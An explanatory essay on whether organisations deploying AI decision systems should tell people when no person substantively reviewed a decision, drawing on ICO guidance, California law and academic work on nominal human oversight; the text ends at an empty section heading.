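# Should AI deployers disclose when a decision received no substantive human review?

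## What it means for a decision to have had no substantive review

Many organisations that use AI systems to score job applicants, set credit limits or suspend accounts have a person approve the result before it takes effect. Some of these people study the case and correct the system's mistakes, while others click through a queue and rarely change a result.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes an ordinary case in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of *Recruitment rewired*, its report on more than 30 employers. An employer uses a tool that puts questions to candidates and gives each an overall score of red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see the scores and answers, and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the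 red ones before rejecting them. Although a human formally rejected every red candidate, in the ICO's view the manager only rubber-stamped those rejections, and the law should treat them as automated.

The employer could have the manager read the red applications properly. It could instead stop asking for the click and tell the red candidates that no one read what they wrote. Or it could leave things as they are. Any deployer faces the same choice. A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system and answers for its decisions, as distinct from the developer that built it. To decide which option is better, it needs a definition of review that a click cannot satisfy.

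### The conditions of a real review

In a substantive review, the person examining the case has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. In a nominal approval step, a person must approve an AI output but does not examine it enough to change the result. An unreviewed decision took effect without substantive review, even if someone clicked "approve".

In the hiring case, information means the candidate's answers as well as a colour. Time means enough minutes per application to read those answers. Competence includes knowing what the score measures and where it tends to go wrong, and authority means that the manager may put a red candidate through to interview. The ICO's manager had the answers on the screen and, as far as the description shows, the power to act on them. The manager did not use them, so the last clause of the definition, which covers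 use, matters a good deal.

Scholars and regulators list similar requirements for effective oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science and concluded that an overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, "epistemic access" to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power and epistemic access correspond to authority and information. Self-control and fitting intentions concern whether the overseer will use them. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on clearing a queue may have the authority and information to review each decision but still not do so.

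*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) under the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In it, the ICO expects a reviewer to be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to alter it, have suitable training, and take the relevant data into account. The National Law Review summarises a shorter test in California's privacy regulations. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

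Neither regulator lists time as a separate condition, which seems an omission. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) list insufficient reaction time among the ways human checks fail, along with insufficient power, incomplete outputs and insufficient training. They add that checks can fail even without these problems, because of fatigue, a lack of courage, or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

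Under this definition, human review is assessed separately for each decision rather than for the system as a whole. The ICO points out that, in a single hiring process, a person can read the successful candidate's application carefully but not the rejected candidate's. For the same reason, it does not count spot checks as human involvement in the decisions nobody checked. It also does not count designing the tool or setting its weights, because that work was done long before any particular candidate applied.

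The definition leaves some cases unclear. A manager who spends half a minute on an amber application has done more than click, but reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as substantive review. The ways of measuring review discussed later resolve some of these cases, but not all.

### Five situations

A decision in which AI played a part can have come about in at least five ways.

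- A person decides with AI help. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a judge who receives a computed risk of reoffending and weighs it alongside legal reasoning and the facts of the case.
- A person substantively reviews an AI decision. In an example from the ICO, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can consult CVs as well, and then decides whether to follow the tool's ranking.
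- A person approves nominally, as the hiring manager did with the red candidates.
- Another AI system checks the decision. A lender might run each refusal past a second model that looks for inconsistencies, with no person seeing the output of either.
- Nothing checks it. Between 2018 and 2022 the ride-hailing company Uber automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, according to the Dutch data protection authority, whose findings the European Data Protection Board summarises in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Uber has appealed against the fine.

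There is no sharp line between deciding with a tool's help and reviewing the tool's decision, because a tool can shape its user's judgement. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement independently. Their hard case is a hospital doctor who has used an early-warning system for so long that the doctor has adopted its way of assessing risk, even when overruling it. The EU's Court of Justice also looked beyond the formal division of labour in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. As Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) read the ruling in *Crediting Humans*, the court treated a process as solely automated if the human decision "draws strongly" on the system's output.

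The border between substantive and nominal review matters more here, and a workflow diagram will not show it. Baum and Laux call a person a "gate" if no decision can take effect without that person's contribution, and a "switch" if the process runs by default but the person can stop or change it. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become, so the hiring manager is "in the loop" in the causal sense. But Baum and Laux stress that someone who clicks "approve" every time without real judgement does not provide oversight by doing so.

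Chiodo and colleagues supply a mathematical version of the workflow. They model the process as a machine that at certain steps hands a question to a person, whose answers make up a function *f*. A question is a "real query" if the possible answers send the machine down branches that do not all have the same set of possible outputs. Stopping the machine altogether does not count as an output. That gives three arrangements:

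- With no real query, the person can only let the machine proceed or halt it ("trivial monitoring"). A route planner that shows a driver one route to accept or refuse works this way.
- With exactly one real query, whose answer becomes the output, the person takes an "endpoint action", such as picking one of several routes.
- With more than one, person and machine work the answer out between them ("involved interaction"), from where and when to travel down to the number of stops.

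By this measure the hiring manager takes an endpoint action, since "interview" and "reject" are different outputs. But the model takes *f* as given and does not require the person to be right. If a manager answers "reject" whenever the score is red, *f* copies the tool's recommendation, and for those candidates the combined system computes what the tool would have computed alone. We can therefore tell from the system's structure how much a person could change, but not whether the person looked at the application.

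A second AI system that checks a decision may catch many errors, perhaps more than a tired manager would. But UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so an AI check, however good, does not take a decision out of that category. Many people who read that a decision "was checked" will probably assume a person checked it.

A decision that no one reviewed can still come from a supervised system. Baum and Laux distinguish control in real time, control after the fact (daily logs or weekly audits) and control in advance, where people set limits on what the system may do. Only real-time control can change the particular decision, while the other two shape later ones. Baum and Laux argue that these two forms of supervision, if well prepared, may protect people better than perfunctory approval of every case. A deployer could truthfully report both that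 no one reviewed a given refusal and that a competent team audits the system every week.

### Who is involved and who appears to be

A nominal approval step makes a process look different from one with no check at all, but how much the results differ is an empirical question. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) ask whether it matters that a human appears to be in the loop, apart from whether one really is. They count a human as being in the loop only if that person has "some form of meaningful discretion in particular cases". A human may or may not be in the loop, and may or may not appear to be, which gives four possible cases.

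| | A human is in the process | No human is in the process |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging technology | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk at a vehicle registration office delivers a refusal and has no power to change it |
| **No human appears to be** | Faux automation: a delivery robot seems to drive itself while remote workers steer it | Full automation: a lottery picks the winners |

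The name in the upper right comes from design, where a skeuomorph is a feature that once had a function and survives as ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. A human can be ornamental in the same way. The clerk in the example tells a driver that the office accepts an insurance card only on paper, listens to the complaint, and explains that no exceptions are possible. Talking to a person suggests to the driver that a good argument might work, even though no argument can change the outcome.

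In faux automation, people do work that appears to be done by a machine. The Kiwibot, a food delivery robot on trial at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019, looked autonomous, but workers in Colombia sent it directions every five to ten seconds. A product can also mislead people about both human and machine involvement. Google's Duplex, a telephone assistant first shown in 2018, did not tell the people it called that they were talking to a machine, and Google later admitted that a human had started about a quarter of its calls.

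A nominal approval step counts as skeuomorphic humanity, as the clerk's role does, though this needs an argument because the hiring manager, unlike the clerk, has the authority to change the result but does not use it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues tie their definition to European guidelines of 2018 that also cover the manager's case. Under those guidelines, a deployer cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", for instance where someone routinely applies a machine's decisions without any actual influence on the result. The manager had no actual influence on the results for the red candidates.

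The appearance can also vary with the observer, a complication that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge and set aside. A candidate rejected two minutes after applying may well guess that the process is fully automated. A regulator who hears from the same employer that a manager makes every selection would see the same step as human judgement.

Carelessness is only one reason such steps exist. Züger and colleagues observe that the GDPR's restriction on purely automated decisions has led organisations to include humans as a formality. They also cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who identified nine roles that a human in an automated process may fill. These include correcting the system, dealing with the public on its behalf, and being held accountable when something goes wrong. A person can be given the last two roles without any real influence on the outcome.

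The table also clarifies the choice for a deployer with a nominal approval step. The deployer can stop presenting the decision as human-reviewed, which moves it down to full automation. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give laws that make chatbots identify themselves as an example of that move. Or the deployer can put a human with real discretion back into the process, which costs money and requires deciding where that person should go. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also allow that a mismatch between appearance and reality may be desirable, but their example is a care robot whose human manner comforts the patient, a very different case from a rejected job application.

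### The parts of a disclosure

A no-review disclosure is a statement that no person substantively reviewed a decision or action. Its usefulness depends on who receives it, whether it covers one decision or a whole system, and what information it includes.

The audience for the disclosure may be the person affected by the decision, such as an applicant, patient or driver. It may be the user, who relies on an AI output or instructs an AI agent and needs to know, before acting on the work, whether anyone has checked it. Or it may be a regulator or the public, who are concerned with whether this kind of decision should be automated at all.

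In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the ICO already gives a general warning that an application scoring below a set threshold may be rejected before a human recruiter can review it. This warning does not tell individual jobseekers what happened in their own case. For solely automated decisions with significant effects, the ICO's draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) therefore calls for information about the actual decision, including the factors that contributed to it, and does not let the deployer simply repeat its privacy notice.

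California comes close to requiring businesses to disclose that a review was only nominal. In *FSOR Appendix B*, a set of replies to public comments, the state's privacy agency confirms that its rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. The National Law Review reports that if a reviewer doesn't meet the three-part test, the business must describe that reviewer's role, for example by saying that the reviewer lacks the authority to overrule the system.

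The content can be that no one reviewed the decision, that only another machine checked it, or how to reach a human, and a single notice can combine them. The following samples are inventions, including the figures. To a job applicant, about one decision:

> Our screening software rejected your application because your answers to questions 2 and 5 scored below our threshold. No recruiter read your application before this decision. If you would like a recruiter to read it and decide again, you can reply to this message and we will answer within one month.

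To a user, about one output:

> An AI agent prepared this expense report. A second AI system compared the totals with the receipts. No person has checked either one's work.

To a regulator or the public, about a whole system:

> Managers must approve every rejection our screening tool proposes. They read the applications for 600 of last year's 10,000 rejections. No person reviewed the decisions on the other 9,400 candidates.

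None of these means the same as the more familiar notice that "AI was used". That notice would be true in all five situations, including that of the judge who weighs a risk score with care, so readers can't tell from it whether a person examined the case. A no-review disclosure applies only to nominal approval, a machine check or no check. The opposite wording, "A manager made the final decision", can mislead just as easily, even though it is literally true of the red candidates.

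Timing also matters. The ICO uses "human involvement" for review before a decision takes effect and "human intervention" for review that the affected person can request afterwards. Only involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated. Intervention happens only if the person asks for it, and the deployer then has a month to act, or three months if the case is complex. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, insisted that a human should have reviewed Uber's decisions first. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were closed, which a later review could not have prevented.

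A review after a challenge can be nominal too. The ICO expects the person who handles the challenge, like one who reviews a decision beforehand, to have authority, training, the relevant data and a real possibility of changing the result. If appeals staff confirm each rejection at a glance, the decisions still have had no substantive review. A notice that promises "human review available" is accurate only if someone will read the file on appeal, and it should make clear that no one has done so yet.

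## The case for telling people that no one reviewed a decision

Suppose the employer with the red, amber and green scores changes only its rejection letter, which used to say that a manager had made the final decision and now says that no one read the application. The same candidates are still rejected, but supporters of disclosure would call this an improvement. Many would add that the employer should also drop the manager's meaningless click and find a better use for the manager's time.

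Lawyers, social scientists and policy researchers have each made part of the case for disclosure, but no single author makes all of it. Most of them set out to criticise nominal oversight, and several prefer a remedy other than disclosure.

### Knowing what to contest

Whether a rejected job candidate challenges the decision, and on what grounds, depends on how the candidate thinks the employer reached it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that people who wrongly believe a human is involved overestimate the chances for someone to intervene or override the decision. They describe the powerless clerk at the vehicle registration office as a "bait-and-switch".

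The hiring case needs a different version of the argument, because the manager could have changed the result. Candidates who believe that a manager weighed their answers have some reason to accept the rejection, since an experienced person was apparently not convinced. If they knew that no one had looked, they would lose that reason. They could then ask for a first human reading, which seems more likely to find a problem than a second one would. They would also have a better idea of what might have gone wrong. Wagner (2019) points out in *Liable, but Not in Control* that automated systems make different errors from people, and that people find those errors hard to predict.

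Disclosure can also help people use their legal rights. A candidate who is told that a manager made the decision has no reason to think that the safeguards for solely automated decisions apply, and so probably won't invoke them.

People can also mistake human decisions for automated ones. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) describes a recruitment system that told candidates to expect evaluation by AI, although a human might do the scoring. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that social media users who think a platform moderates posts automatically will complain about the software, even when a human moderator made the mistake.

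All this assumes that people draw conclusions from the apparent presence of a human and act on them. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues support that assumption with examples, not data, and how people behave after a disclosure is a separate question. A bare notice that no one read an application also gives the candidate less than they need, because it doesn't explain why the score was low. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure lets people challenge the basis of an erroneous decision, but the disclosure it discusses covers the proxies and procedures behind the decision.

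### Choosing whether to automate

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also argue that a society has to decide whether it is comfortable with automating a given kind of decision, and that it can't do so if the automated decisions look like human ones. They worry that a familiar human face will lull people into accepting forms of automation they would have rejected after a debate.

Hidden automation also leads people to the wrong remedies. If large employers automate most rejections but have managers sign them, and the rejections turn out to be unfair, legislators may well call for better training of managers when they should call for tests of the software. Some citizens would want hiring to be openly automated, and others would want managers to make the decisions again. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues regard that as a political disagreement with no technically correct answer, so they want the public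 to settle it.

They add that no one can weigh the harm of such a deception against its benefits without knowing about it. So even someone who defends presenting a decision as human-reviewed needs someone outside the deployer to know that it received no substantive review.

A public register of automated decisions, or yearly figures sent to a regulator, would serve the purpose of this argument without a notice to every applicant, and might serve it better. In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) similarly asks for automated systems whose workings are public, so that citizens can debate the values built into them.

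### False reassurance

When people object to an algorithm, its owners often answer that a human makes the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that rely on this answer in some form. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore give the public a false sense of security, make flawed systems look legitimate, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff.

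Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because there is no reason to use the scores if they may not change any sentence, and they can improve sentencing only by changing some. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough and whether it should affect a sentence at all, instead of relying on judicial discretion to avoid both questions.

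Judges do depart from risk scores, so *Loomis* is not a case of nominal approval. Green's critique is also much broader than the case for disclosure, since he thinks even effective oversight would lend legitimacy to some unjust uses of algorithms. But his point about reassurance applies with more force to nominal review, which doesn't provide the promised oversight. A deployer that admits no one reviewed its decisions has to defend the system on its merits. It can't praise its algorithm for objectivity and precision and then call it a mere "second opinion" when people worry about its limits, as Green accuses the Austrian Public Employment Service of doing.

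*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) gives the practice its name. In greenwashing, a company uses flattering language to make its products look better for the environment than they are. In humanwashing, the language exaggerates human involvement, mainly through the phrase "human in the loop". Wilson and colleagues blame writers and commentators as well as companies. They suggest a test, which starts with whether the human takes part in training the system or in its decisions. If the human takes part in decisions, the next step is to establish what effect the human has on them and whether there is evidence of it. If there is no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing. The hiring manager's role in the red rejections would fail this test.

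Wilson and colleagues identify a motive for humanwashing, though they do not measure how common it is. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that one did. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review industrial disasters and describe a related hazard, which is that organisations carry out risk-management activities for their own sake, whether or not these reduce risk.

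### Who takes the blame

A nominal approver is also a convenient person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, because the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong. Within two weeks, newspapers blamed the accident on human error. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the factory-fitted automatic braking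 for when its own system was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. The safety driver, who may have been watching a video, faced possible criminal charges.

Green's example from Detroit is closer to an approval step. Police arrested a Black man based on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but he holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

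Wagner calls nominal human approval "quasi-automation". He describes European border police who receive automated suggestions about which air passengers to search. In theory they may ignore the suggestions, but he reports that they follow nearly all of them, partly because the police use the searches to test the system's predictions. The officers are personally liable for mistakes, while the software's developers are not. Wagner's evidence is fairly thin, since it comes from conversations with people who know these systems. One of his seven criteria for identifying nominal approval is how much liability the operator carries. The more liability operators carry, the more likely it is that the organisation included them to have someone to hold liable.

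If an employer has told candidates that no one reviewed their applications, it will find it hard to blame a careless manager later. I think this is plausible, but the sources don't establish it. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The operators she discusses faced emergencies, unlike someone clearing a queue of applications. She also notes that human operators don't always take the blame for a system's failure. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer.

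### A better use of the time

Approval takes time even when it achieves nothing. In the invented notice in the previous section, managers approved 9,400 rejections without reading the applications. At ten seconds each, those approvals would take about 26 hours. In that time, a manager could spend ten minutes reading each of about 156 applications. These could be applications from applicants who appealed, a random sample of the rest, or those that fell just short of the threshold.

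Deployers can rarely review every decision properly. Clyde observes that a company with enough staff to do so would not need the automation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. It lists better ways to use reviewers, such as having them form a judgement before they see the machine's, or auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed with it. But it warns that people who only watch aggregate results are slow to notice harm to individuals, so sampling can't replace appeals.

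Disclosure does not oblige the employer to spend the 26 hours this way, and the employer could keep the savings. UK law does push in the right direction, because an employer that acknowledges solely automated decisions must let people obtain human intervention and contest the result. Technology's Legal Edge (2026), a law-firm blog, expects many employers with large volumes of applications to take that route, because real human involvement in every decision will often be impractical.

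### Does disclosure license automation?

A supporter of disclosure can still oppose unreviewed decisions in some settings. Green says governments should not respond to his critique by removing human oversight. He would ban some uses, and would leave decisions mainly to an algorithm only if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. In other cases, he would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, show that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. Wagner wants the rules for full automation to cover rubber-stamped decisions too, hoping this will lead employers to give their reviewers more time, training and authority. Clyde would keep automated decisions out of high-risk settings for now. Someone could hold any of these positions and still want deployers to disclose, in the meantime, when no one reviewed a decision.

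Critics reply that disclosure may lead more employers to stop reviewing decisions, because a sentence in a letter would be enough to make an unreviewed rejection seem acceptable. Supporters answer that employers already automate, and that having a person approve decisions in name only makes this seem acceptable. The ICO's key finding on recruitment was that many employers who use automation are probably relying on solely automated decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), most of the employers the ICO looked at believed that their tools only supported human decisions.

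This answer works for the red candidates, who lose nothing when the employer admits what it was already doing. It works less well for the amber candidates, because the manager read some of their applications, and an employer that can send a notice instead might decide to end that reading too. So the answer shows that disclosure is better than concealment where review is already a formality, but not that the remaining real review would survive disclosure.

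### What has to be true

The case depends on several claims of fact, which its authors mostly assume.

- Nominal approval catches few errors. If a bored manager still stops a fair share of wrongful rejections, dropping the click will hurt the candidates whom it would have saved. The employer could then keep the click and disclose how little it involves. That would preserve every argument above except the one about time.
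- People take "a manager decided" to mean that someone considered their case, and they contest decisions more often, or more effectively, once they know otherwise. They might instead conclude that there is no point.
- Someone with the time and authority to change the result reads the appeals.
- Deployers put at least part of the time they save into checking.
- Legislators, regulators or journalists notice the disclosures and act on them.
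- Deployers know which of their decisions no one reviewed, and are willing to say so. Most of the employers in the ICO's study seem to have been wrong about this, so they would have to look into their own processes before they could write an accurate notice.

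## The case for requiring human review instead of a label

The employer with the red, amber and green scores could also stop misleading its red candidates by having the manager read what they wrote. Many regulators, unions and civil liberties groups want the law to push employers to do this, and regard a notice that no one read an application as a poor substitute for reading it. Other people would keep even the manager's cursory click because they think it does some good, and they may doubt that real review will ever come. Their position is hard to reconcile with the first, because people who want real review usually think the click is useless or harmful.

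The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). It wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds the familiar conditions that reviewers have authority and time.

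### Decisions that call for a human

Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the 2026 California law that requires a human to corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision based mainly on an automated system. At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, he said that workers deserve "dignity and a real person using judgment and compassion". The unions behind the law also wanted human review to prevent algorithmic bias. For that purpose, when the California Federation of Labor Unions (2025) backed an earlier version, it wanted reviewers to supply corroborating evidence for each decision.

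If human review is required to prevent bias, a fairer system could make it unnecessary, but no improvement to the system would do so if review is required for the sake of dignity.

In *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch Data Protection Authority asked what a person adds to a decision. It collected answers from the literature, including empathy, conscience, experience and moral ability, but admitted that this was perhaps its hardest question to answer clearly. Its examples are more helpful, such as that of a civil servant with a background in social work who might once have visited a family at home to assess its finances. Now the family fills in an online form. Some families' circumstances are too complicated for the form, and a person with enough freedom can make an exception for them.

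That argument is still largely about getting the decision right. In work that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite, Brennan-Marquez and the legal scholar Stephen Henderson argue that equality requires decision-makers and the people they affect to be able to change places, however good the decisions are. Unlike a hiring manager, who was once an applicant and may be one again, a scoring tool will never be in the applicant's position. On this view, an employer that used a perfectly accurate algorithm to dismiss people would wrong them even if it disclosed that it had done so.

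The argument from dignity doesn't support nominal approval, because a candidate whose application gets only a glance has received no one's judgement or compassion. The argument also needs limits. McNerney told Capitol Weekly, in *Shaping AI's effect on employment in California*, that he wants employers to use these systems, with human oversight. The seriousness of a decision doesn't settle where those limits fall. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that people may prefer full automation for some very high-stakes allocations, such as lotteries, because they want no one judging who deserves what. The Dutch authority accepts that human bias can be a reason to use an algorithm, and an applicant whose accent tends to make managers mark them down might reasonably prefer the tool.

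A deployer could also answer that it offers human review to anyone who asks. People can then still get a human judgement, but whether they do depends largely on how hard it is to request one.

### Moving the work onto the affected person

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and advocacy group, thinks it is very hard to fight a bad decision. In comments on the ICO's draft guidance, EPIC (2026) argued that the regulator underestimates what people lose in the process. They have to find the right procedure, gather evidence and wait for an answer, and in the meantime they may have no public housing or food support. A successful appeal can also come too late to repair the mistake, as when an employer wrongly rejects someone and gives the job to another candidate.

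The person affected by a decision is badly placed to find a mistake in it. An employer can compare thousands of results from its tool, while each candidate sees only one. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly complains that AI developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers. It wants whoever is best able to prevent harm to be responsible for preventing it. Under the same principle, a deployer could not leave applicants to find its errors.

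Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of the 9,400 unread rejections in the earlier sample notice were wrong, and that one in twenty rejected candidates asks for a human reading, whether or not the rejection was wrong. Even if the person handling appeals never made a mistake, appeals would correct only about 15 errors. A manager who read every application and noticed only a third of the errors would correct 100. Appeals would correct more if wrongly rejected candidates were more likely to appeal, but many of them cannot know that their rejection was wrong.

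Supporters of disclosure can reply that the red candidates already carry this burden and don't know it. The objection therefore counts mainly against a deployer that replaces real reading with a notice. A deployer can lighten the burden, for example by letting candidates request a reading with one click and keeping the job open until the request deadline passes. That would slow hiring, so few employers would probably do it unless they had to.

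### When a label becomes a licence

Neither EPIC nor the Joint Committee objects to telling people how a decision was made. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that people should know when AI is used in decisions that affect them and should have redress. California's law likewise combines corroboration with a notice to the worker. Critics of disclosure warn that employers will settle for the notice alone. Employers have a financial motive to do so. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the law because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

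But a nominal approval step can act as a licence too. SmarterArticles (2026), in *No Robo Bosses Act*, recounts a dispute over dismissals at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity "without input from supervisors". After The Verge, a technology news site, published the letter in 2019, Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone and said that supervisors could override it. SmarterArticles worries that the new law will let employers give much the same answer and cite a reviewer's signature to support it.

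Whether deployers can use a label to avoid human review depends mostly on what they have to do after admitting that no one reviewed a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a deployer whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it ran on its own, and then put effective oversight in place. If deployers had to add effective oversight after admitting a lack of review, they could not use the label to avoid it.

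EPIC fears that an employer could avoid the ICO's guidance in a different way, by having someone just press a button. The ICO's view of the red candidates suggests that the ICO wouldn't accept this if it knew. The harder problem is that a regulator may not be able to tell from outside whether that person reviewed the decision.

### Reasons to keep a weak approval step

Hardly anyone defends a nominal approval step for its own sake. Most arguments for keeping one come from people writing about other subjects, and several depend on the unstated assumption that the approver pays at least some attention.

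One argument is that even a glance catches absurd errors. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes a sum look large enough to suggest fraud, which a person would quickly recognise as a typing mistake. In another of its examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. The comma is visible on the screen, but finding the appointment takes more than a glance because the reviewer must have the worker's calendar and open it.

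A reviewer who notices an error must also be able to correct it. The authority describes a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never been told how to change anything in the system. Software can also catch some absurd errors more cheaply than a person can, for example by holding any sum a hundred times larger than usual. So this argument is strongest for mistakes that are obvious to a person but that nobody thought to write a rule for, and how common those are would have to be measured.

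Baum and Laux also argue that someone who watches a system and decides not to intervene still contributes something, because that person would have stopped a faulty output. This is true of an attentive observer, but the manager who rejects red candidates at a glance contributes little, because that manager would have let most faulty rejections through.

#### A name on the decision

EPIC argues that a human, unlike a system built on generative AI, can explain a decision and bear clear liability for it. A reviewer's signature might therefore improve accountability, because the reviewer would have to answer for the decision later and, knowing this, would take more care in making it.

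Neither works if the person who signed could not have known about the error. A manager who had ten seconds and a coloured score can't explain why the candidate scored badly, and the threat of blame can't make the manager notice something that wasn't on the screen. That threat could even make review worse. The Dutch authority warns that reviewers may hesitate to contradict an algorithm if their employer punishes them harshly for mistakes. Agreeing with the tool is then safer, because a reviewer who wrongly overrides it has no one else to blame.

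If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask the organisation why its system allowed so many alerts to pile up and why its procedures gave so little help. This suggests that the signature would be better coming from the executive who chose the tool and set the managers' caseload. That executive could have known how little the managers were reading, and could have changed it. The executive could sign a yearly statement about the system as a whole. The EDPS describes a proposal along these lines by the legal scholar Johann Laux, under which organisations would have to justify in detailed reports why they deploy an automated system at all.

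The law's concern for appearances gives little support to the manager's signature, though lawyers might still defend it as part of a visibly fair procedure. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues observe that the law sometimes protects appearances even where they make no difference to the result. In the United States, for example, a judge must step aside if he or she merely seems partial. But the parties then get another judge who really considers their case, which a nominal approver doesn't do.

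#### Stopping the system and taking over

The best reason to keep the approval step may come from safety engineering. Nothing takes effect until someone approves it, so the process stops by default when the approvers stop. An employer that discovers a fault in its screening tool can tell its managers to approve nothing, and they already have the screens and the authority they need. The step also slows the system down, and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, whose work Crick summarises, count such friction among the purposes a human can serve. However, a deployer could get both benefits without nominal approvals by installing an off switch and delaying each decision by a day.

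Taking over an automated system's work is much harder than stopping it. The EDPS draws on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She noted that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She also noted that designers leave operators with an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks that the designers could not automate.

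The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how badly a sudden handover from automation to a human can go. The EDPS attributes it partly to pilots who relied on automated systems they did not understand well enough and lacked the means to fly the aircraft manually when those systems failed. Hiring is more forgiving than flying, and a manager who has a week to relearn how to assess applications may succeed. But clicking "reject" keeps the manager in the process without giving them any practice in assessing applications, so the skill decays.

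The working conditions that reviewers need can be just as hard to restore. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the authority to change its classifications. According to the EDPS, the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Instructing advisers to check the classifications properly would not have solved these problems.

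#### Easing people into automation

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues concede that a "human gloss" on an automated process has some benefits. It can make the process easier to use, because sudden change disrupts people's habits and rituals. They give the example, which they warn may be apocryphal, of a cake mix that sold poorly until the manufacturer made home bakers add a fresh egg. A human gloss can also spare people's feelings. In 2019 a family in the United States was upset that a doctor had told a patient he was dying through a robot's video screen, though they did not object to how the doctor had reached the prognosis. Finally, a human presence can ease the move to full automation. The researchers accept this as a reason to keep it in the short to medium term, but not permanently.

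Most of the benefits they weigh against the cost of deception don't depend on deceiving anyone. A recruiter could phone a candidate and say, "Our software turned you down, and I'm calling to explain what happens next." The candidate would hear from a person and get an accurate account. Only the argument about transition gives a reason to hide the truth temporarily, and a deployer that relies on it ought to set a date for ending the deception.

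### What it takes to make review real

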